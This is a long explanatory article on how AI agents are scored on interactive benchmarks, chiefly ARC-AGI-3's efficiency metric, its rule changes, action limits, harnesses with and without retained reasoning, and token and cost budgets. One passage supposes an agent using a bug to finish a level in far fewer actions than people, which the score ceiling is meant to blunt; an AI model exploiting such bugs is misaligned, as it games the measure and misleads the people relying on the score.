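N is the number of trips. For trip i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the robot's path. A robot can succeed by stopping just short of the goal, so pᵢ may be slightly less than ℓᵢ. The maximum in the formula caps the robot's credit at 1 in that case.

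Corridor's shortest solution takes 20 actions. Run 1 took 24 and scores 20/24 = 0.83, run 2 took 55 and scores 20/55 = 0.36, and run 3 never reached the exit and scores 0. The average of the three scores, the SPL, is 0.40.

Very different robots can have the same SPL. One that completes every trip by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest path on half its trips and fails the rest. Anderson and colleagues call SPL a stringent measure and expect 0.5 to be a good result in a complex building the robot has never seen. They suggest measuring people's SPL on the same trips to find out what a good score is.

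The shortest route is a harsh standard for a game without instructions, because nobody can find it without first working out the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* tracks three human reference points. The lowest is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. The next combines the best first-time result on each level, even if the results come from different people. The gap between these two shows roughly how many actions the best newcomers use to explore. The third is the human baseline, on which the agent's score depends.

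### How RHAE is calculated

Relative Human Action Efficiency starts with a score for each level the agent completes. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took,

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores 0. Squaring makes the penalty for extra actions much steeper than in SPL:

| Agent's actions | Credit without squaring | Credit with squaring |
|---|---|---|
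| Same as the baseline | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 67% | 44% |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |
| 5 times | 20% | 4% |
| 10 times | 10% | 1% |

*ARC-AGI-3* justifies squaring the ratio by arguing that half credit is too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The ceiling of 1.15 limits the effect of levels where the agent needs far fewer actions than people. Without it, if people need 20 actions and an agent uses a bug to finish the level in 2, the squared ratio of 100 would outweigh the scores from all the other levels.

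ARC Prize then combines the levels of each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score is the smaller of two numbers:

- the weighted average of the level scores
- the weights of the completed levels divided by the weights of all levels

The second number is a cap that stops an agent from using its bonus on early levels to make up for levels it never finished. The final RHAE is the unweighted average of the game scores.

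Suppose a game has five levels with human baselines of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 actions. An agent completes the first four in 5, 8, 40 and 60 actions and doesn't finish the fifth:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (1.56 before the ceiling) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
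| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the weighted average is 5.05/15, or 33.7%. This is below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, so the agent's score is 33.7%, even though it has completed four of the five levels.

The agent could have doubled its score in either of two ways. If it had also finished level 5 in 50 actions, it would have scored 67.0%. If it had played levels 3 and 4 at the human pace and still failed level 5, its weighted average would have been 68.7%, which the cap reduces to 66.7%. Under RHAE, an agent that fixes its slow play therefore scores almost the same as one that learns to finish the hardest level.

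The sources differ slightly on when to apply the ceiling. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio and then squares it, while the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation cap the squared score. With the original ceiling of 1, the order didn't matter, because 1 squared is still 1. With a ceiling of 1.15, the printed order would allow a level score of 1.32, and the agent in the example would get 36.0%. The documentation's version is the better guide because *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the official scorer.

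Under that version, an agent gets the full bonus by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and that bonus can offset a weaker result on another level. An agent that completes the first four levels of the example in 4, 9, 18 and 27 actions can take 59 on the last, nine more than the baseline, and still score 100%. The formula therefore doesn't require an AI to match or beat the human baseline on every level to score 100%, although ARC Prize says that is what the score means.

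### The objections of March 2026

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. The rules were stricter then, because the baseline for each level was the second-best human action count and no level could score more than 100%. Critics argued that the scoring made the gap between people and AI look larger than it was. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also said that the 100% score for people and the AI scores were not on the same scale, since only the AI scores measured efficiency.

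One complaint was that the score squares the ratio of human to model actions. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that the metric was meant to discount brute force and that its formula was a fairly standard one inspired by SPL. That is true of the ratio, but SPL doesn't square it. Squaring can't explain much of the low scores, though. If the official limit of five times the human count used the same baseline as the score, every completed level had a ratio of at least 1/5. Removing the square would then multiply a score by at most five, raising 0.37% to less than 2%. Even full credit for every completed level, however slowly the model played it, would have given no more than about 9%.

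The choice of the second-best human as the baseline drew more criticism. ARC Prize picked the second-best action count separately for each level, so a person had to keep up with a different fast player each time. One critic estimated that a typical person who solved 60% of the levels and took 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)², or about 27%. Chollet answered that the participants were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, and that even the best of them took far more actions than an ideal first play would need. His answer is compatible with the critic's estimate, since a baseline can fall well short of ideal play and still be too high for most people.

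ARC Prize changed the rules in April, after people and agents had submitted nearly a million results on the public games. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice could make the smallest action count impossible to reach, so a baseline close to that count partly rewarded luck. It therefore changed the baseline from the second-best human action count to the median. ARC Prize had also seen players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% overall, so it raised the score ceiling from 100% to 115%.

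ARC Prize puts the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is plausible for AI models that scored below 1%, but surprising for people. In the previous section's example, four people finished a level in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. Their average score for that level rises from 73% under the old rules, with a baseline of 30, to 98.5% under the new rules, with a baseline of 40. People who failed to finish would score zero under both sets of rules, which reduces the change in the overall average, but it's hard to see how the rise could be as small as half a point.

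The third objection was that the score doesn't show how much of a game an agent completes. In a game with six levels, an agent that finishes every level in five times the human number of actions scores 4%. An agent that matches people on the first level, which is a tutorial, and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%. Chollet defended the weighting as a way to reward harder levels, but this doesn't help a reader tell the two agents apart. The April changes did not fix this. The easiest remedy is to publish the share of levels completed next to RHAE.

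Even with the new baseline, a score of 100% is above the human average, because the baseline still leaves out everyone who failed to finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published play logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its own models had done badly, but anyone can check the estimate against the logs. The estimate also falls within momom2's earlier guess of 40% to 80%. An agent that scores 60% on the public games is therefore probably ahead of the average tester, although it is 40 points below the benchmark's human reference.

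momom2 raised a further objection to the revised score, which is that it can't measure play better than a person's. Since about 7% fewer actions earns the maximum, an agent gains nothing by saving another 50%. This hardly mattered when every model scored below 1%, but it matters now.

### What the five-times limit costs

Chollet said in March that stopping agents at five times the human action count made practically no difference to the final score. He is right about the level itself, because an agent that needs more actions than that would get less than 4% of the level's credit.

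But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next. Take the same five-level game, and suppose an agent matches the human baseline everywhere except on level 3, where it needs 120 actions instead of 20. Without a limit, level 3 adds almost nothing and the other levels earn full credit:

(1 + 2 + 3 × (20/120)² + 4 + 5) / 15 = 80.6%

With the limit, the agent has to stop after 100 actions on level 3. It keeps the credit for levels 1 and 2 and gets nothing for the rest:

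(1 + 2) / 15 = 20%

Level 3 accounts for only about half a point of the difference. The other 60 points come from levels 4 and 5, which the agent would have played as well as a person. If the agent finishes level 3 on action 100, it goes on to score 80.8%, but if it needs one more action, it scores 20%.

Han and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They report that the official software allows five times the human baseline number of actions per level and 12 hours of running time, and that many runs reached one of these limits before the game was finished. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a version of the official set-up that showed it images instead of grids of numbers. When they replaced the limits with 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, its RHAE rose from 47.32 to 51.66.

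A gain of 4.3 points is much smaller than the 60 in the invented example, but it's large enough to matter when comparing two models with similar scores. Han and colleagues changed the action and time limits together, so the gain may come partly from the extra time. Their action limit also wasn't looser in every respect. In the game wa30, the human baselines add up to 1,843 actions, so an agent limited to 2,000 for the whole game could take only slightly more actions than one human playthrough. Han and colleagues report that raising the limits further brought no substantial benefit.

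A tester who wants to save money without this side effect could let the agent continue past five times the baseline but give it no credit for the slow level. The agent in the example would then score 80%. Letting a stuck agent continue costs more, so the tester would still have to set a higher limit.

### What Astra's action counts showed

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By definition, at most half of the people who finish a level can beat its baseline, so Astra was clearly more efficient than a typical successful newcomer. In these runs, the harness carried the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. Astra finished nearly every level, so the result doesn't come from a handful of easy ones.

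Before the launch, ARC Prize thought that AI might learn to finish the games but would still need far more exploration than people. It now says that this is still true of brute-force methods, but that leading models show a more all-or-nothing pattern. Once such a model has learned how a game works, it generally plays within the range of human efficiency.

The official limit could produce part of this pattern, because the software stops an agent at five times the human number of actions, so slower successes never appear in the data. However, results under looser limits suggest that the pattern is real. In the three sets of runs in which Rodionov's agents solved all the public games, they used at most 10,111 actions per set, while the human baselines for those games add up to 17,135.

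Han and colleagues found the same with a harness that lets a model look back at stored images of the game. Claude Opus 5 completed all 25 public games in 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human total, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed them in 9,126. As in Rodionov's runs, the models may have been trained on the public games.

The instructions also differed. Han and colleagues told their agents to finish "with as few game actions as possible". The official prompt for AI models gives winning as the only goal, and OpenAI points out that the models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them. The human testers had the same prompt, and their bonus for solving a game didn't depend on how many actions they took. Some of the gap between Han and colleagues' agents and people may therefore reflect their different goals. This doesn't explain Astra's result in the official test, where the prompt had no instruction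 to limit actions.

If models either play a game efficiently or fail to grasp it, RHAE mostly measures how many levels they complete. Han and colleagues' results nearly fit this pattern. Opus 5 scored 100 on every game, although it used 80% as many actions as humans on bp35 and only 20% as many on m0r0. On wa30, GPT-5.6 Sol used 986 actions and Opus 5 used 612, but both scored 100.

The one exception was ls20, which GPT-5.6 Sol completed in 1,135 actions, compared with a human total of 776. The model scored 75 on this game because the score includes efficiency. Its success rate would have been the same for ls20 as for the other 24 games.

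ARC Prize argues that efficiency is still worth measuring because a completion score can't show how much experience an agent needed to learn a game. That is a good reason to count actions, but a weaker reason to rely on RHAE, which discards most of the information once an agent is faster than people. Han and colleagues also report total actions. When they showed GPT-5.6 Sol the same games in 3D, its RHAE fell from 99 to 84, while its action count more than doubled to 20,640. The action count is a much better indication of how much harder the games had become for it.

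Another option is to compare strong agents with a tougher reference, such as the best first-time human result on each level. This would distinguish between agents that both score 100 today. However, a record on a single level may owe a lot to luck, which is why ARC Prize stopped using the second-best player as its reference.

Action counts are most useful for distinguishing agents that understand a game from those that search for a solution. The search programs that led the 2025 preview contest, for example, needed thousands of actions per completed level. Outside games, an agent that learns by trial and error may break something or use up a resource with each try. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the number of actions as a stand-in for several things, including risk, time and computing power. It is a reasonable stand-in for risk but a poor one for computing power, because an agent can do any amount of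 computation between actions.

### SpeedrunBench and the race against human records

While RHAE compares agents with people new to a game, *SpeedrunBench* compares them with the records of speedrunners, who practise a game for years to finish it as fast as possible. Patronus AI and researchers at the University of Washington built the benchmark from ten games, including Super Mario Brothers, Pokémon, Mario Kart 64 and some open-source counterparts. The score is generally the number of game frames an agent needs to reach a goal, such as the end of a level or the first badge in Pokémon.

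In the *online* setting, the agent looks at the screen and chooses the next input or a short series of inputs. Three agents won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, so a success rate would rank them equally, but Claude Opus 5 took about four times as many frames as the human record and Grok 4.6 nearly twelve times as many. Opus 5 lost much of its time by blacking out twice, which happens when all of the player's Pokémon faint. Kimi K3 got no further than collecting the Pokédex, an early step toward the badge.

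If a tester put these frame counts into the RHAE formula with the record as the baseline, Opus 5 would score 6% and Grok 4.6 less than 1%. These scores would be poor estimates of how the agents compare with ordinary players, who would also be much slower than the record. *SpeedrunBench* gives no figure for a newcomer. The record is apparently the opening of a run through the whole game, so the runner may not have been trying to reach the first badge as fast as possible.

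In the *offline* settings, the agent doesn't watch the screen at all. It works on a complete list of inputs, frame by frame, from switching on the game to reaching the goal:

1. The agent submits a list of inputs.
2. The software replays it in the game.
3. The agent learns on which frame it reached the goal, or that the run failed.
4. It edits the list and tries again, for up to 200 turns in the main tests, and the fastest successful run counts.

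In *offline-seed*, the agent starts from an existing run that works but is slow. In *offline-scratch*, it has to find a working run by itself. The researchers compared the two settings on the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario. The starting run for offline-seed took 9,498 frames. These are three of the eight agents that finished in both settings:

| Agent | Best result from the slow run | Best result from scratch |
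|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 frames | 1,844 frames |
| GLM 5.3 | 8,412 frames | 1,845 frames |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 frames | 2,405 frames |

Of the eleven agents, the eight that reached the goal from scratch all did far better without the example. *SpeedrunBench* suggests this is because agents with a working run make small changes to it and keep its slow route. The example still helped the three weakest agents, which never reached the goal from scratch. Those three have no frame count in that setting, so an average of the finishers' times would leave them out.

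On Pokémon Blue, agents started from Opus 5's online run. Kimi K3 shortened it the most, by 24.4%, mostly by avoiding one of the two blackouts. The improved run takes about 121,000 frames, which is still three times the record. Kimi K3 had failed to reach the badge when it had to play from the screen, so improving an existing run and playing the game are different abilities.

An agent can save much less time when the starting run is already excellent. The researchers gave GPT-5.6-sol a run through all of Super Mario Brothers that took 18,834 frames. A person had made the run in 2003 with software that allows frame-by-frame input, and others have since made faster ones. After 200 turns, GPT-5.6-sol had saved three frames, or about a twentieth of a second. When the researchers asked for a combination of two such runs, the result was 26 frames faster than the better of the two.

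The number of practice attempts also has a large effect. In a further test where agents could replay many versions of a run within a single turn, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds on the first level of Super Mario Land. *SpeedrunBench* concludes that the number of replays can matter more than the choice of model.

The frame count in *SpeedrunBench* doesn't include those replays. If an agent tries 200 runs of about 1,844 frames each and submits the best, it has played nearly 370,000 frames, but its score is 1,844. RHAE would count every action in the failed attempts. An agent could therefore do very well offline in *SpeedrunBench* by testing hundreds of small changes, even if it would be slow to learn an unfamiliar game. Speedrunners also practise a route many times before they set a record, so comparing agents with them is fair only if the tester reports how many attempts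 each had.

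## Thinking, memory and code that the action budget does not count

An action budget limits an agent's moves but not what it does between them. An ARC-AGI-3 agent can reason for ten minutes, reread its notes or run a program a million times before it presses a key, without adding to its action count. If the tester counts only moves, an agent can improve its score by replacing moves with computation.

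In Corridor, an agent can search for a solution in its own code instead of using counted actions. Suppose it knows how the key and the door work, but not that there is a blade beyond the door. It writes a short program that imitates the game and searches it for the quickest way out. The search finds a 19-step route, but in the real game the blade hits the player on action 16 and resets the level. The agent adds a blade that falls on every second action to its program, searches again and finds the 20-action solution. It reaches the exit after 36 counted actions, 16 in the first attempt and 20 in the second.

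The second search covers at most 120 situations, because the player can be on any of 15 squares, the key can be in four states (on the floor, in hand, used on the door or wasted on the cupboard), and the action number is odd or even. Trying left, right, up and wait in each situation takes at most 480 simulated moves, none of which count. Computation can therefore replace the real moves an agent would make looking for a route. But the agent still had to take 16 real actions to find out about the blade, because computation can't supply a rule that the agent has had no chance to observe.

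### How Schema plans inside a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe a harness built around this idea. It has four operations, which the language model can combine as it sees fit:

1. The model writes a program that describes how the game works. One part of the program turns the grid of colours into objects, and another part gives the effect of each action on them.
2. The harness replays every action so far through the program and lists the places where its predictions differ from what happened. The model uses the list to correct the program.
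3. The model sets a target and runs a search inside the program for a series of moves that reaches it. The target can be the end of the level or a situation that would settle an open question about the rules.
4. The harness carries out the plan in the real game, one action at a time. It compares each result with the program's prediction, and at the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and hands control back to the model.

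In symbols, the program P computes (ô, z′) = P(z, o, a), where o is the current screen, a is the action, z is the program's memory from earlier, z′ is the updated memory and ô is the predicted next screen. Feeding ô and z′ back into P with another action predicts the screen after that, so the model can look many moves ahead without taking any actions in the game. In one example from ls20, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but the key turns blue. The model learns from the mismatch that something on the level changes colours, and it can add that rule to the program before planning again.

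Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their own models. These are the RHAE scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which the models may have met in training:

| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
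| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

In the official harness, which has no tools, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. The coding tools already let an agent keep notes and run code, so access to code can't explain the rise from the second column to the third. With Schema, Fable 5 finished all 183 levels using 57% of the human action total.

To find out which parts of the harness matter, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten games with the longest human baselines. The full harness scored 72.9%. Without the check against past play it scored 62.3%, without the search tools 59.2%, and with written notes in place of the program 58.8%. Removing the move-by-move check in step 4 lowered the score the most, to 52.4%.

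On one level of ls20, the agent without search tools had a program that correctly reproduced all 252 moves so far, but it planned its route by hand and needed 233 actions instead of 65. On an earlier level, the agent without the move-by-move check assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of that agent's actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

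The same substitution works when a mistake loses a life. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules and few lives. With GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives, while a basic harness won 11 and lost 96 lives. At maximum effort, Schema won 21 games and the basic harness won 19. A program apparently helps less when the model thinks for longer, so the two kinds of uncounted work can partly replace each other.

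Programs also serve as memory. In MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to find, the Schema agent learned around action 2,600 that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after its conversation had been summarised at least 20 times, it used the same rule in a new ice maze to plan a 38-action route to a gem, which it followed without a wrong prediction. After 20,673 actions it had 30 gems, compared with 23 for the same model in Codex with similar token use.

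### Programs compared with plain notes

Rodionov tested whether an agent needs such a program at all. All four versions of the agent could write and run code. The first had to maintain only a written description of the game's rules. The second also had to maintain a program that simulates the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth also received ready-made tools for checking it against the record of play. Each version played every public game once per setting, with these RHAE scores:

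| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Notes and program | With simplification | With checking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The requirement to maintain a program helped in only one of the four settings. The version with checking tools always came first, but it also used the most computation. Rodionov measures this in *cost tokens*, which weight each kind of token by its price:

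cost tokens = repeated input / 60 + other input / 6 + output

For GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the full set of tools raised the score by 2.3 points over notes alone and used 3.3 times as many cost tokens. With notes alone, raising the effort from high to extra-high added 13.7 points and used only 8% more cost tokens.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the notes-only agent completed every level and scored 96.0, while the agent with checking tools scored 98.8. Rodionov concludes that, for this model on these games, the answer to the question in the paper's title is no. The checking tools reduced total actions from 10,111 to 7,758 but increased usage from 30.6 million cost tokens to 103.5 million, or about 31,000 cost tokens for each action saved. A score based only on actions reflects the saved actions but not the extra tokens.

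This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that Schema lost 14 points when notes replaced its program. But they used a weaker model and tested it on the ten longest games, where there is more to keep track of.

As a plain agent running in Codex on the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% in Zeng and colleagues' baseline and 96.0% in Rodionov's notes-only version. Rodionov's software instructed the agent to keep a description of the rules and to analyse each death. These instructions may account for much of the gap, although the two tests also differed in other ways. If so, a good part of Schema's lead over its baseline might come from telling the agent how to work, and less from the program.

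### From the Duke harness to Astra's two scores

ARC Prize at first kept harnesses off its official leaderboard, partly because of the Duke harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three other public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The tr87 score shows that the model could read the screens and use the controls. ARC Prize also concluded that a harness built for some games doesn't work on others.

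That second conclusion is less certain, because the harness did carry over to one of the two games, both new to the researchers, and bp35 is among the hardest public games for people too.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official harness was holding its models back. After every move, the harness kept the model's visible reply but discarded its private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its own short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most its last 42 screens, while some levels take people more than 300 actions.

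OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it swapped the cut-off for *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model had no new tools and no hints about the games.

ARC Prize then ran its own comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games. Its *standard harness* carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its replies. The *provider adapter* keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores and approximate costs that ARC Prize reports:

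| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between the standard harness and the adapter is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Effort made a large difference only when the model had to rely on its notes.

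Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than none in the standard harness. This may be because a model with its hidden reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness preserves. At low effort, the model may do that thinking in its hidden reasoning, which is lost. ARC Prize doesn't say whether this happened.

Astra made good use of its notes. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" and listed the coordinates of each operation's button. Even so, the adapter cost less to run at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. Better memory can therefore save computation as well as actions, whereas Rodionov's checking tools saved actions but used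 more computation.

The gap has persisted in later models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using an adapter:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra is 20.5 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in the standard harness but only 2.5 points ahead when each uses its provider's adapter. Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it.

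A reader who doesn't know about the two harnesses can easily overestimate a new model's progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. TNW found that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement but leaves more than a third of the points to gain.

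### LongPuzzleBench with and without code

Memory was the main difference between Astra's two harnesses. In their LongPuzzleBench runs with and without code, Zhang and colleagues varied the agent's tools instead. With code, agents could write programs that analysed the screenshots and planned moves, although every change to the game still had to come from a click, drag or key press. Zhang and colleagues barred them from reading the game's source code or hidden state in both settings. The last column gives the share of steps in the code setting that consisted only of looking at the screen or using the controls:

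| Agent | Success without code | Success with code | Plain steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 76.1% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 71.1% | 88.3% | 8.5% |
| Kimi-k3 | 56.7% | 70.6% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 67.2% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.9% | 39.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 33.9% | 36.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 82.8% | 80.0% | 41.1% |
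| GPT-5.6-Terra | 48.3% | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 45.0% | 39.4% | 52.5% |

When they could write code, six agents improved, three got worse and one stayed level. The three got worse partly because they gave up more often. The size of the gains did not correspond to how much an agent relied on programs. Kimi-k3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash improved by about the same amount, although Kimi-k3 took plain steps most of the time and DeepSeek seldom did.

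GPT-5.6-Sol made far fewer calls to the game on the hard tier of Maze Paint when it could use code. Without code, it made between 47 and 84 calls per level, half of them just to look at the board, and ran out of its one hour on the tenth level. With code, it copied the board into a program, had the program search for a solution and then replayed the solution's 18 to 44 swipes. Most levels after the first took three or four calls, and it finished all ten in under 18 minutes.

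Using code reduced the time needed much more than the number of actions. On levels that the same model solved both with and without access to code, and where it used code to compute something, the typical level took 60% as long with code but still needed 92% as many clicks, drags and key presses. Code sped up the thinking, but solving the puzzle took nearly the same moves. The comparison excludes levels that the model could solve only with code. Still, it shows that whether code looks like an advantage depends on whether the tester limits time or actions.

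Zhang and colleagues treat scores with and without code as different measurements. Without code, a high score means that the model itself read the board and found the moves. A score with code also reflects its ability to write down the board accurately and choose a search algorithm. They use the results without code to measure visual puzzle solving, and they recommend reading each with-code score alongside the share of plain steps. They caution that the tools in the two settings differ in speed and in how they connect to the game, so the gaps between their scores don't isolate the effect of code.

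A company that wants a puzzle solved can ignore all of this and use the better score. But a search program can hide a model's inability to predict that a move will block it later, which is a problem for researchers who are testing for that ability.

### A shared harness or the provider's own

The case for a shared harness is that it holds everything but the model constant. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a score should measure a model's general intelligence, not the human ingenuity in the software around it. People came to the testing center without special preparation, and models should be tested without it too. In September, ARC Prize added that the standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions.

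OpenAI argues that nobody uses its models with their reasoning deleted after every move, and that a test run this way measures them under conditions they weren't built for. It trains them to reason in private and to keep that reasoning during a conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex both preserve it. OpenAI recommends that testers use the same settings as its customers.

OpenAI has the better argument about what Astra can do. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that help with any long task, whereas the Duke harness contained strategies for playing games. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that providers would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. The comparison with people also supports using the adapter, because human testers can remember their thinking between key presses. However, the testers had no code interpreter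 or scratch pad, so an agent that writes its own simulator has help they lacked.

ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code, where the model built separate programs for each game. In the maze game tu93, it wrote one program to find routes, one to fight guards, one to predict patrols and one to compare its predictions with the screen. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

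The advantage of the shared harness is that outsiders can inspect more of what happens. In the adapter, the model's reasoning passes from one move to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and a provider could in principle add other help behind the same interface. The shared harness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use its provider's own tools where the tester can't see them.

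A common interface also disadvantages some models more than others. A model that habitually writes thorough notes will lose less when its private reasoning is no longer available. The standard scores therefore rank models partly by how well they keep notes for themselves, which is a narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize decided to publish both scores on its leaderboard and to label each with its harness. This is the right choice, because a buyer who saw only 62.7% would underestimate Astra, and a reader who compared 99.9% with another model's standard score would overestimate Astra's lead.

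### Budgets in tokens, money and hardware

Testers can also report or limit the resources that an action budget does not count. ARC Prize plots each score against the cost of the run. A model that uses much more computation to gain a few points appears slightly higher and much further to the right on that plot.

Cost in dollars is easy to understand, but it covers different things for different players. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. If they finished 42% of their attempts, as they did on the public games, each finished game cost about $35, or about a tenth of Astra's cost. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. This is a poor comparison with an AI bill, which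 also covers the provider's hardware, staff and profit.

Prices also depend on how the tester pays, so two testers could report very different costs for running the same agent on the same games. Rodionov used subscriptions and declined to convert the token counts into dollars. An early trial with pay-per-use access cost about five times the projection, because the provider recognised less of the input as repeated and charged more of it at the full rate.

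Counting tokens avoids that problem, but tokens from different models aren't equivalent. In the LongPuzzleBench setting without code, GPT-6-Astra processed 101 million input tokens at an estimated cost of $130, while DeepSeek 4.1 Flash processed 1,126 million for $15. Which model reached a limit first would therefore have depended on whether the limit was set in tokens or dollars. Astra also solved far more puzzles, so a tester comparing success per dollar would have to decide how much a harder puzzle is worth.

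Code can raise or lower the cost of running an agent. Running the same ten models on LongPuzzleBench cost about $550 without code and $297 with it, because agents with code sent fewer screenshots and requests. On DiG-bench, Zeng and colleagues put the cost of each cleared level at $3.40 with Schema and $4.00 without it. Schema was more expensive on early levels, where the agent was still building its program, and cheaper from the ninth level on. Rodionov's checking tools never saved as many tokens as they used. Because the work of building a program comes before any savings, it makes more sense in a long game that keeps reusing the same rules.

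The third option is to limit the hardware. In the ARC Prize 2026 contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, the winning agents had to be able to run offline. An offline agent can't send its screens to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude and can use only the models and programs stored on its machine. The machine's speed and the running time therefore limit how much the agent can compute.

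Teams adapted by making small models write code. In June, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with an agent called The Duck (the name is unrelated to the Duke harness), which ARC Prize describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to results ARC Prize released on December 4. A team called Fields Model came second.

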